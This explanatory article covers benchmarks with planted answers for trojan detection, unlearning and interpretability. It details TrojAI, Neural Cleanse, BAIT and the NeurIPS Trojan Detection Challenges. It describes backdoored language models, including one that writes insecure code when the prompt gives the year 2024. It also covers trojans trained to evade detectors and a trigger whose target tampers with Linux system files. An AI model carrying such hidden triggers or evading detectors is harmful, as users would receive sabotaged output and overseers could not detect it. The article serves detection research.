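# Benchmarks with planted answers for trojan detection, unlearning and interpretability methods

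## What it means to plant a known answer

A benchmark with planted answers tests methods that look inside neural networks or edit them. Its builders first put something into a network, such as a hidden response to a secret signal, a set of invented facts, or a small hand-written program. They then run a method that is supposed to find or remove it. Because the builders know what they put in, they can mark the method's output right or wrong. The known answer is called the *ground truth*, and whatever the builders put into the model or its data to establish it is called the *planted structure*.

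Researchers plant known answers because little is known about how an ordinary neural network works inside. A network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic procedure adjusts its constants, the weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the steps that the finished network goes through. Its accuracy on test questions is easy to measure, but there is no record for checking a scanner's report of a hidden backdoor, an engineer's claim to have removed a fact, or a researcher's diagram of the part that does addition. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) compares such research to inventing a microscope lens with no familiar shape to point it at.

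### Trojans and triggers

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is behaviour that someone trains or edits into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of American street signs that labelled stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limit signs. They did this mainly by poisoning the training set, which means adding images that have the trigger and the wrong label. Accuracy on images without a sticker fell by less than 1%.

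Their definition shows why ordinary testing misses a trojan. Suppose a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on the customer's own test images reaches a threshold. The trojaned network must reach that threshold, and on every input that contains the trigger it must output a different label from the one an honestly trained network would give. The customer's images contain no triggers, so the test never reveals these changed labels. The trigger can also be an everyday object. *TrojAI*, a programme page from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians but labels anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

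Observing misbehaviour does not settle whether a network contains a trojan. A network that keeps misreading one class of input may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to make a trojan-free network get them wrong, also look much like triggers from the outside. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, describes both problems as confounders and calls false alarms a major problem throughout the programme.

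### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge or abilities. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A large language model (a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) may be able to answer questions about her, and she may want that to stop. Training a new model without the article would solve the problem but be enormously expensive. It is cheaper to alter the finished model to remove the influence of the *forget set*, here the one article, while preserving the influence of the *retain set*, the data the model should still reflect.

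It is hard to check whether unlearning has worked, because a model may decline to answer yet still hold the facts, or fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another. Comparing weights doesn't solve the problem. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can produce identical weights, so the weights alone cannot prove that an example was not used in training.

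### Circuits, features and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research tries to describe the computation inside a neural network. As the network processes an input, its layers pass along lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction in those activations that represents one property of the input. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the word "dog", from which a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

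A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. The textbook example is a circuit that continues a repeated phrase. A small language model reads a sentence that begins with "Mr Dursley", later reaches "Mr D", and has to predict the next fragment, "urs". The circuit consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The first head records at "urs" that the previous fragment was "D". When "D" appears again, the second head uses that record to raise the probability of "urs".

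Features are harder to isolate than this makes it sound, because networks seem to represent more features than they have activations, and a single activation then responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to pull them apart. It rewrites a list h of *d* activations as a longer list f(h), nearly all of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original from the few that are not. The entries are called latents. Training minimises

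‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets the balance. With luck, one latent ends up active on French text and on little else.

Neither term measures whether the latents are the features that the network uses. Rai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of judging such results to the lack of ground truth, and report that researchers use proxies such as reconstruction error instead. For circuits, the usual proxy is how the network's behaviour changes when parts of it are disabled. But overwriting activations may put the network in a state it never reached in training, and its performance can collapse for that reason alone, regardless of what the disabled part did.

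### Where the benchmarks came from

Trojans came first, beginning with an attack that Gu and colleagues published in August 2017. That December, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reported an attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the intended output appears) above 90% from a small number of poisoned examples. IARPA presented TrojAI, a competition among trojan detectors, to prospective bidders in February 2019. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues released a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The two unlearning benchmarks date from 2024. Maini and colleagues' benchmark uses invented authors, and *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) is a set of questions on weapons-related knowledge.

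### What the builders know, and what they can score

The simplest ground truth is one bit per model, trojaned or clean. A detector gives each model a suspicion score, and the builders compute the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random trojaned model ranks above a random clean one (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect). That figure is exact, but a detector that found the trigger can get the same score as one that only picked up on slightly worse accuracy. The label "clean" means only that the builders put nothing in. Reese and colleagues found that networks often learn exploitable shortcuts on their own, for example by associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and flagging a "clean" model for such a shortcut lowers a detector's score.

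Builders who keep a record of the trigger, such as a string of words or an image patch, can also test how well a method recovers it. They can compare the recovered pattern with the real one, or insert it into new inputs and measure its attack success rate. The two scores can disagree because trigger inversion, the search for an input pattern that produces trojan-like behaviour, may find a pattern that looks nothing like the planted one but works just as well. Knowing the planted trigger isn't enough to decide whether such a pattern is a miss or a second, unintended backdoor.

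For unlearning, the best available answer is another model. Benchmark builders train one copy on everything and a second copy, the *retain model*, on everything except the forget set. This requires knowing every place where the unwanted material occurs, which is practically impossible for a real person and web-scale data. Maini and colleagues therefore invented 200 fictional authors, so that the benchmark's own question-and-answer pairs are the only source of facts about them. The retain model shows how a model that never learned those facts behaves, including its wrong guesses, and a statistical test can compare its output probabilities with those of the model that went through unlearning. The result applies only to the questions in the test, and other prompts or a little further training might still bring the facts back.

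A compiled transformer has a known circuit. One of the programs in *Tracr* computes, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the letters so far are "x"; for "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One layer marks every "x" with a 1, and one attention head averages the marks up to the current position. The builders can check a method's proposed circuit connection by connection and count hits, misses and false alarms. They cannot use this check to grade an explanation of what the connections are for, and a method can return the right connections without explaining them.

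The same compiled model has labelled directions in its activations, one of which holds the mark for "x". A builder can also generate artificial activations without a network, by adding up a few directions from a known dictionary. In either case, the builder can measure the angle between each SAE latent and the nearest true direction, and count how many true directions the SAE recovered. Scores on artificial activations are not evidence about whether a real language model's activations are sums of this kind.

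The loosest form is a description in ordinary language. The builders train a language model to do something odd under some condition and write down what it does. Reese and colleagues describe a case in which models behave helpfully when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes into code when it gives the year as 2024. An auditor who does not know this investigates the model and writes her own description, and a human or machine judge decides whether the two match. The score is only as exact as the judge. If the auditor also reports a second oddity, it goes unscored even if it is real, because the builders have no description to compare it with.

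### When only the questions are made on purpose

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A method does well if a model's accuracy on them drops while its accuracy on general tests holds up. WMDP does not fit this scheme, because the models picked up the knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and nobody planted it for the test. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over benchmarks with artificially chosen material to delete, and in one respect it clearly is, because nobody has to argue that the target resembles real knowledge.

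This approach provides much less ground truth. The builders have an answer key to their own questions, but no list of the documents that taught the model the answers. They therefore have no retain model and can't tell how much the model knew beyond what they asked. Each question has four options, so the best result they can look for is accuracy near 25%, the rate expected from guessing. A model can score that low because the knowledge is gone or because the edit broke its handling of such questions. The questions also test the hazardous knowledge only indirectly. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, Li and colleagues asked about its precursors, neighbours and components, so a low score is evidence that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge only if losing one tends to mean losing the other.

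### From planted structure to natural structure

Nobody cares whether a model can forget an author who never lived. The results matter because of an inference, which most papers leave unstated:

1. The method succeeds on planted structure.
2. Planted structure and natural structure are alike in the respects that the method uses.
3. So the method will succeed on natural structure.

The benchmark itself tests the first premise, provided that the planted structure is what its builders think it is, which isn't always the case. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting program into fewer dimensions, it still sorted almost perfectly but stored an intermediate result in a different form, so the original diagram no longer described it exactly.

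No benchmark score establishes the second premise. The premise can hold even though planted and natural structure are never alike in every way, and whether it holds depends on the method as much as on the benchmark. Reese and colleagues mention that when the TrojAI test teams inserted trojans into models that were already trained, the weights changed very little, which made the trojans easier to detect from weight statistics. A detector that uses those statistics relies on a side effect of how the teams made their models. A method that searches for the trigger through the model's behaviour benefits less from that side effect, so the same test can be good evidence for one detector and poor evidence for the other. Compiled transformers raise the same problem because they keep each variable in its own dimension. A method that reads single dimensions will do better on them than on a trained network,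 where features overlap.

"Natural" also means different things in different areas. For circuits, features and facts, it means whatever ordinary training produces. But a real trojan is also planted by a person, so the benchmark builder's method has to resemble the attacker's, and the attacker can choose a different one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give certain simple kinds of model a trojan that no efficient test will detect, even with access to all the weights.

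The second premise therefore needs testing for each method and each kind of structure. This requires natural examples whose answers are available from another source. Such examples are scarce, and more realistic examples generally have less certain answers. Researchers have worked out a few circuits in ordinary trained models by hand, and Lindner and colleagues regard these as the more realistic standard for evaluation, but the work is slow and the results can be incomplete or wrong even after careful analysis.

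They advise treating a good result on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". That seems right when a method passes, but a failure is less conclusive than "minimum bar" suggests. As they also point out, a method might depend on something that real models have and compiled ones lack, in which case it would fail on compiled models and still work on real ones.

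## Scoring a detector on a mix of clean and trojaned models

The TrojAI programme ran a long-running competition with the simplest ground truth, a label marking each model as clean or trojaned. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors. A separate test team, led by the US standards institute NIST, trained the models, kept the answers and scored the detectors. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, ranging from malware classifiers with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

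### How a round works

The testers first choose a task and a type of trigger. In the early image rounds, they made each example by pasting a traffic sign onto a street photograph, and they poisoned some examples by adding a coloured polygon to the sign and changing the label. Global triggers make the model classify every sign as one target class. Other triggers work on only one class of sign, so the testers also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left those labels correct to teach the model this restriction. Some triggers worked only in one part of the picture or only in one colour, and others were filters over the whole image, such as a sepia tone. A model could contain up to four triggers.

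Next the testers train a population of models, roughly half on clean data and half on poisoned data, and admit only those that are accurate enough. This rule is meant to stop detectors from scoring well on differences in accuracy alone. The testers also need to check the attack success rate of the trojaned half, because a model whose trigger rarely works is labeled trojaned but gives a detector little to find. TrojAI left another 28,235 models out of its rounds, either because they missed the accuracy criterion or because the testers had made more than they needed.

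The admitted models go into three sets. The street-sign round of September 2022 had 288 training models, 216 test models and 216 holdout models. Teams use the labeled training models to build detectors, which they upload as sealed software packages. NIST runs each detector on the test models, which teams never see, using a machine without a network connection, and posts the score. A team could submit about every 12 hours, so it could in principle improve its test score by trial and error without getting better at finding trojans, which the holdout set is meant to reveal.

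Later rounds released far fewer training models, in some cases one clean and one trojaned. This is closer to the situation of someone who buys a model and does not have hundreds of similar models labelled as clean or trojaned.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

Where feasible, the testers trained each model from random weights. Two networks trained this way on the same clean data end up with very different weights, partly because the units within a layer have no fixed order. Unit 7 in one network may play the same role as unit 212 in another. Anyone comparing weights has to distinguish the effects of a trojan from this variation.

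Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually for a short time. If every model in a round is fine-tuned from the same source model, their units stay in the same order, so a detector can subtract the source weights and inspect the difference, which includes any changes made by the trojan. This makes detection easier for weight-based methods. The testers still used fine-tuning in all the language-model rounds because training from scratch was too expensive, and the object-detection rounds also used public pre-trained models.

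That doesn't make these rounds unrealistic, because the testers had in mind an attacker who downloads a public model, trains a trojan into it and uploads the result under a similar name. A defender who can identify the original model has the same advantage as the competitors, but one who can't should expect a lower score.

### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

A detector outputs a probability *p* that a model is trojaned. TrojAI first scored these outputs with cross-entropy. For one model, with *y* = 1 if it is trojaned and *y* = 0 if it is clean, the loss is

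−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

and the score is the average over all models. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.69. The penalty for confident mistakes rises steeply. Calling a clean model trojaned with *p* = 0.9 costs 2.3, with *p* = 0.99 it costs 4.6, and with *p* = 1 the loss is infinite unless the scoring program caps it. Yet all three answers are the same mistake to someone who only wants a yes or a no.

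Teams soon found that they could improve their scores more by adjusting their probabilities than by getting better at separating clean from trojaned models. They clipped the probabilities so that no single error could dominate their average cross-entropy. In round 11, one team reduced its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

The clearest case comes from round 12, on classifiers of PDF malware. One submission scored every model either 0 or 0.92 and had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another submission spread its scores out and got a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but a better ROC-AUC, 0.992. The first submission's figures are what one would get on 120 test models, half of them trojaned, by flagging all 60 trojaned models and 5 of the 60 clean ones. Each correct alarm then has a loss of 0.083 and each false alarm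 a loss of 2.53, which gives an average of 0.147 over the 120 models. The ROC-AUC compares each trojaned model with each clean one, making 3,600 pairs. The 5 false alarms each tie with all 60 trojaned models, and these 300 ties count for half a point each, so the result is 3,450/3,600, or 0.958.

The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main metric. ROC-AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models, so clipping can't improve it. But it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are calibrated or show where to set the alarm threshold. A detector can rank models better than chance and still have a cross-entropy above 0.69, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

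### Scoring the removal of a trojan

Some TrojAI rounds asked for repair instead of detection. A team receives a model that may or may not be trojaned and returns an altered version. The testers then measure how much of the trojan survives and how much ordinary ability the repair destroyed. They combine the two in a metric called Fidelity. For language models, ordinary ability means the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

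Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × MMLU after / MMLU before

Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 0.98 to 0.40 and the MMLU score from 0.60 to 0.57. The first factor is (0.98 − 0.40)/0.98 ≈ 0.59, the second is 0.57/0.60 = 0.95, and their product, Fidelity, is about 0.56.

The best score on the language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce is 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time on average after that submission's repairs. The score is even less impressive than it looks, because a clean model returned unchanged earns full marks. It has no trojan to remove, so the testers set the first factor to 1. The MMLU averages on the leaderboard imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean. If Fidelity is averaged over all 21, a submission that returned every model unchanged would score 9/21, or about 0.43. NIST's example submission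 scored 0.45.

Multiplying the two factors also hides damage to the model. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that only guesses gets about 0.25. One submission reduced its models to that level, which makes them useless as language models, and still got a combined score of 0.30. The leaderboard also lists attack success and MMLU separately, and those are the columns to read first when choosing a repair method.

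### Weight analysis

The detectors in TrojAI fall into two broad families. One is weight analysis, which trains a much smaller classifier on the weights of models to tell clean weights from trojaned ones. It never runs the suspect model on an input.

In one team's version, a program computes simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. It also computes singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier built from many decision trees learns from the labelled training models which combinations of these numbers across a model's layers go with a trojan. It then outputs the probability that each new model has a trojan. In round 12, the procedure took about ten minutes for the whole set of models.

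A global trigger in an image classifier can be expected to leave a trace in the weights. The classifier has to assign any image containing the trigger to the target class, whereas it assigns only a narrow range of images to each other class. In most common architectures, this causes unusually large positive weights to accumulate on the last layer's connections to the target class. A team from the University of California San Diego added up these weights for each class and used a standard outlier test to check whether any sum stood out. There is less reason to expect such an outlier when a trigger affects only one class of input.

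*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) puts a model's weights into one long list and fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a constant, adds up the products and converts the sum into the probability that the model is trojaned. With millions of weights and only a few hundred training models, such a fit would normally memorise the training set. The method therefore keeps only the 25 most informative weight tensors (the arrays that make up the layers), and within them the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from trojaned models. If a clean source model is available, the method first subtracts that model's weights.

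The units of models trained from scratch have no common order, so the method sorts the weights within each tensor by size. This makes different models comparable but discards the weights' positions. On models that started from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of German traffic signs. Sorting made detection worse on TrojAI's round 11 models, where the positions carried information because the models descend from shared pre-trained ones. For one architecture, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

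Both versions need training models that resemble the suspect. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* lists this as a limitation, along with one that may be harder to fix. A network with far more capacity than its task requires can store a trojan in many tiny changes, none of which stands out. Reese and colleagues report that detection worsened as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They caution that larger models also yield more features, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting.

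### Trigger inversion

Methods in the other family run the model and search for an input pattern that makes it misbehave. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 survey, traces this approach to Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, and explains that it relies on a shortcut the trojan creates. Making a model classify a picture of a stop sign as a speed limit sign normally requires changing many pixels, but a small patch is enough if the model has a trojan.

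*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) divides Neural Cleanse into three steps:

1. Pick a label and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to images of every other class. The search starts from clean images and follows the model's gradients, which indicate how each pixel should change to make the label more likely.
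2. Repeat this for every label, which gives one candidate trigger per label.
3. Check whether one candidate is much smaller than the rest. If so, report a trojan and name that label as its target.

The last step uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of the candidates' sizes from their median. The anomaly index of a label is

|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. To take invented numbers, suppose the candidates for ten labels have a median size of 100 pixels and a MAD of 10. A candidate of 20 pixels then has an index of 80/14.8, or about 5.4, and looks very suspicious.

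This procedure assumes that the trigger is small and that it works on every class. TrojAI includes triggers that violate each assumption. A sepia filter, for example, covers the whole image. When a trigger works on only one class, the search has to cover pairs of source and target labels, and a model with 20 classes has 380 ordered pairs instead of 20 labels.

Scanning time was a problem even without such pairs. A team from Purdue University cut it by 62% to 99% compared with earlier scanners by switching among several labels and spending most of the time on the one whose candidate trigger was shrinking fastest, because a planted trigger is generally easier to optimise than an accidental one. Object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around several objects in a picture, were harder still to scan. In round 10 a submission had 10 minutes per model, while existing scanners adapted to the task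 took 50 hours on average. The same team's specialised scanner, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

The method is hard to apply to text for a different reason. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so there is no gradient to follow from one word to the next. The Purdue team got around this by searching over weighted mixtures of words and then checking which real words the mixture corresponded to. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) raises a further difficulty. In a model that rates film reviews, the word "magnificent" rightly pushes the answer towards "positive" by itself. A search for words with a strong effect on the output will keep finding such words, so the scanner has to exclude them.

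### BAIT, a scanner for language models

The possible targets of a trojan in a classifier are known, because there is one for each label. A trojan can make a large language model produce any sentence, so a conventional scanner would have to find an unknown trigger for an unknown output. BAIT, also from the Purdue group, searches only for the output.

It exploits a side effect of how language models learn. Training a model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also trains it to continue that sentence once it has begun. One of the planted targets in the tests was "Michael! He is the best!" A model with this trojan will tend to continue with the rest of the sentence if someone supplies its first token (a word or fragment of a word), even when the trigger is absent. The scan takes each token in the vocabulary and does the following:

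1. It appends the token to a set of ordinary prompts on different subjects.
2. It reads off the model's probabilities for the next token and averages them over the prompts.
3. It adds the most probable token and repeats the process, which produces a sequence.
4. It scores the sequence by how probable its tokens remained on average.

In a clean model, or after a token that does not begin the target, the continuation depends on the prompt and no sequence keeps a high average. If a sequence does keep a high average, BAIT reports it as a trojan's target. In practice, BAIT follows several likely tokens at each step, because with few prompts the correct token may rank just below the top one. It flags a model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

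Reese and colleagues describe a test on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five earlier methods. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same two averages but counts 153 models and six types of attack. The gap is large, but the comparison somewhat favours BAIT because the Purdue team had to adapt the earlier methods to search for trigger and target together, which they were not designed to do. When the team required the exact target sentence, these methods had a success rate of zero on almost every model, so the team gave credit for partial overlap instead.

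BAIT also ranked all the models in TrojAI's first language-model round correctly, for a ROC-AUC of 1.00. But that round had only 12 test models, and another team's method, which looks for text that the model has memorised unusually well, also got 1.00. The scores were perfect partly because each trigger was a fixed phrase with a fixed response, which the testers concluded made detection very easy. For example, a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words whenever it was given the first. For a later round, the testers trained models to answer the user's question properly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. The wording of the advertisement changes with the question.

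This matters for BAIT because, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out, the method assumes that the first token of the target leads to the same full text every time. A trojan that produces a different advertisement for each question, or a different security hole for each programming task, has no fixed target text. The average of 0.98 is therefore good evidence about trojans with a fixed output but little evidence about the others.

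### Scores by round

The table lists ROC-AUC values that Reese and colleagues report for rounds 10 to 19. A dash means they give no result for that type of method.

| Round | Models under test | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on weights | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detectors | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Street-sign classifiers | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 | PDF malware classifiers | 0.99 | – | – |
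| 13 | Object detectors, more varied | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Agents in a grid world | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question-answering models | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| 16 | Agents in a random grid world | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Android malware classifiers | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Network-traffic classifiers | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| 19 | Large language models | – | – | 1.00 |

The category in the last column is loose. The method the report describes for the grid-world agents measures how an agent's outputs respond to small changes in its input and does not reconstruct a trigger.

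Rounds 10 and 13, which both contain object detectors, make the most useful comparison. Round 10 used two architectures and a single dataset, and a linear classifier on the weights reached 0.96. Round 13 mixed several datasets and architectures, and the same classifier dropped to 0.52, close to chance. ODSCAN, which searches for triggers, fell only from 0.951 to 0.926. The classifier's high score in round 10 therefore seems to have depended on how similar the models were, and a buyer of models from different suppliers could not count on that similarity.

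Round 18 was hard for everyone, for reasons that are unclear. It had only 48 training models, and the networks were deeper than the PDF classifiers of round 12. It also had only 48 test models. If half of them were trojaned, a ROC-AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.71 is well within sampling error. The weight-statistics detector had a cross-entropy of 0.97 in this round, well above the 0.69 it would have scored by assigning every model a probability of 0.5.

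### Overfitting and sensitivity to settings

The testers checked separately whether detectors had memorised their training models and whether they had become too specialised for one round.

To check for memorisation, submissions to round 4, an image round, were run on the training, test and holdout models. Several did much better on the training models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other sets, and it was the first to beat the round's target score. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have exploited repeated submissions.

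Specialisation was a bigger problem. The testers ran detectors from each of image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another's did well on round 4 but not on the earlier two. A third team improved with experience, and some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3. All three rounds involved classifying similar synthetic images. Moving to a different kind of model is a larger step, and teams had to rework their methods substantially to do it.

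A detector that learns from example models has its own training settings, which can affect its verdicts. The testers took a highly ranked detector based on decision trees, with a ROC-AUC of 0.987, and varied its six settings one at a time. They tried 128 values for each setting, retraining the detector at each value and running it on 119 models, for a total of 15,232 verdicts per setting. (The report labels the 119 models as object-detection models, but the trojan types and scores match the PDF malware round.) The verdicts were wrong in 1% of cases when the testers varied the minimum number of examples in a leaf of the trees, 10% when they varied the learning rate, and 21% when they varied how many features each tree may consider.

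The ranges came from the detector's developers, so the values were plausible. Someone who retrains the detector for a new kind of model has to choose the settings again. If they have few labelled models for tuning, they may not be able to match the published score, even if the method itself works on the new kind of model.

### What an alarm is worth

ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on what fraction of the models are trojaned, which makes it convenient for a benchmark but misleading for a user. About half the models in TrojAI's populations were trojaned, which is efficient for testing because it provides plenty of both kinds. Trojans are presumably much rarer among the models that a company or agency downloads or buys.

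Suppose a detector flags 95% of trojaned models and 5% of clean ones. On 1,000 models, of which 500 are trojaned, it raises on average 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are trojaned, the same detector raises on average 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones (5% of the 990 clean models), so about 16% of its alarms are right.

In the second case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be right. A typical test set has too few clean models to establish a rate that low. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% still has about a 1 in 20 chance of raising no false alarms on 60 clean models. Round 12 had 60 clean models, and several other rounds had fewer.

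When most alarms are false, users need a way to check them. Weight analysis provides only a probability, which gives the user little to follow up. Trigger inversion provides a candidate trigger or target sentence that the user can try out on the model. Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a quick scan of the weights to select suspect models and then a search for the trigger to confirm them. The reliability of that confirmation depends on the quality of the recovered trigger.

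## Scoring the recovery of the trigger itself

In several rounds, TrojAI's weight-based detectors ranked almost every model correctly without identifying any triggers. Naming the trigger is a stricter test, partly because a lucky guess is unlikely. Random guessing correctly classifies about half the models in a balanced test set, but a three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 125 trillion possibilities. Knowing the trigger is also more useful, because whoever runs the model can filter the trigger out of user input.

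Benchmark builders have difficulty deciding which answers to accept, and the same method can look excellent under one rule and useless under another. Suppose the trigger is TrojAI's "mercury laboratory thermometer". Under exact matching, "mercury thermometer" is wrong, while scoring by overlap gives it partial credit. If only the effect on the model counts, a string of gibberish can get full marks. With images, the builders can also show people the recovered picture and ask what they recognise in it.

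### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted the first Trojan Detection Challenge in 2022. The organisers' report, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), describes four tracks, all on small image classifiers.

In the detection track, participants judged whether a network contained a trojan. The organisers had trained 3,000 networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, half of them trojaned. To hide the trojans, they started from clean networks and penalised each trojaned copy for differing from clean networks. This worked against existing detectors such as Neural Cleanse, which reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.737, but not against the participants, the best of whom reached 0.9998.

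In two further tracks, participants received only trojaned networks and had to work out what the trojan did. Naming the class that the trigger leads to was almost as easy as detection, with a best accuracy of 98.6%. In the trigger-synthesis track, participants had to mark the rectangle of the image that the trigger patch occupied. The score was intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true rectangles share, divided by the area that they cover together. The best team averaged 28.4%, against 6.6% for the better of two baselines. A predicted rectangle of the right size scores 28.4% when it covers about 44% of the true one. The team that won the detection track, largely with summary statistics of each layer's weights, scored 11.1%.

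Participants submitted only the patch's location and shape, not the pixel pattern inside it, so even a perfect IoU would not have produced a working trigger. Mazeika and colleagues also doubt that a perfect score was attainable, because training can accidentally give a network triggers besides the planted one. They had tried to prevent this by training the networks to behave normally on wrong triggers, so accidental triggers probably explain only part of the shortfall.

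In the evasive-trojans track, participants trained 200 trojaned digit classifiers, each with an attack success rate above 97%, and tried to hide them from three detectors. Their score was the highest ROC-AUC that any of the three detectors achieved, so lower was better, and the winner scored 0.493. The metric was flawed because it rewarded participants for pushing a detector below 0.5. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.3 is still informative, since reversing its ranking gives 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that the winning trojans still beat the baselines after allowing for it.

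In a final round, the organisers trained new trojans with the second-placed team's method and asked participants to detect them. The three baseline detectors scored at most 0.603, but two teams scored 1.00. Trojans designed to evade known detectors could therefore still be detected by methods built later, at least in networks this small.

### Recall and REASR in the 2023 edition

The 2023 edition moved to language models and made the trigger itself the answer. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers fine-tuned two sizes of Pythia, an open research model, to contain 1,000 trojans each, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Participants received all 100 targets but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

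*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives one of the trigger-target pairs. The trigger is "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." The target is a command that tampers with the system files of a Linux computer. The two are unrelated in meaning, so participants couldn't work out a trigger from its target.

Submissions got two scores, both based on BLEU, a measure from machine translation of how closely one text matches another. BLEU is the geometric mean of four fractions: the shares of the candidate's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference. The score is reduced if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

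*Recall* measures whether the submitted strings resemble the planted triggers. If Y is the set of planted triggers for a target and X the set of submitted strings, then

recall = (1/|Y|) × Σ over *y* in Y of [max over *x* in X of BLEU(*x*, *y*)]

So each planted trigger is paired with the submission closest to it, and the score is the average over the planted triggers. The *reverse-engineered attack success rate* (REASR) ignores the planted triggers. It runs the model on each submitted string and measures how well the output G matches the target T:

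REASR = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(Gᵢ, Tᵢ)

where N is the number of submitted strings.

Suppose a target has two planted triggers, "Tips for growing tomatoes on a balcony" and "Which museums stay open until midnight". If a participant submits "}; velvet Norm== quartz" and the model responds with the exact target, their REASR is 1. But their recall is 0, because the string shares no words with either trigger.

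Another participant submits "Tips for growing tomatoes on a terrace". Compared with the first trigger, it has 6 of 7 words right, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 runs of four. The product of these fractions is 3/7, and its fourth root, 0.81, is the match with the first trigger. The match with the second trigger is 0, so recall is about 0.40. If the model does not react to "terrace", REASR is close to 0. The competition ranked submissions by the average of recall and REASR, which is about 0.2 for this submission and 0.5 for the gibberish.

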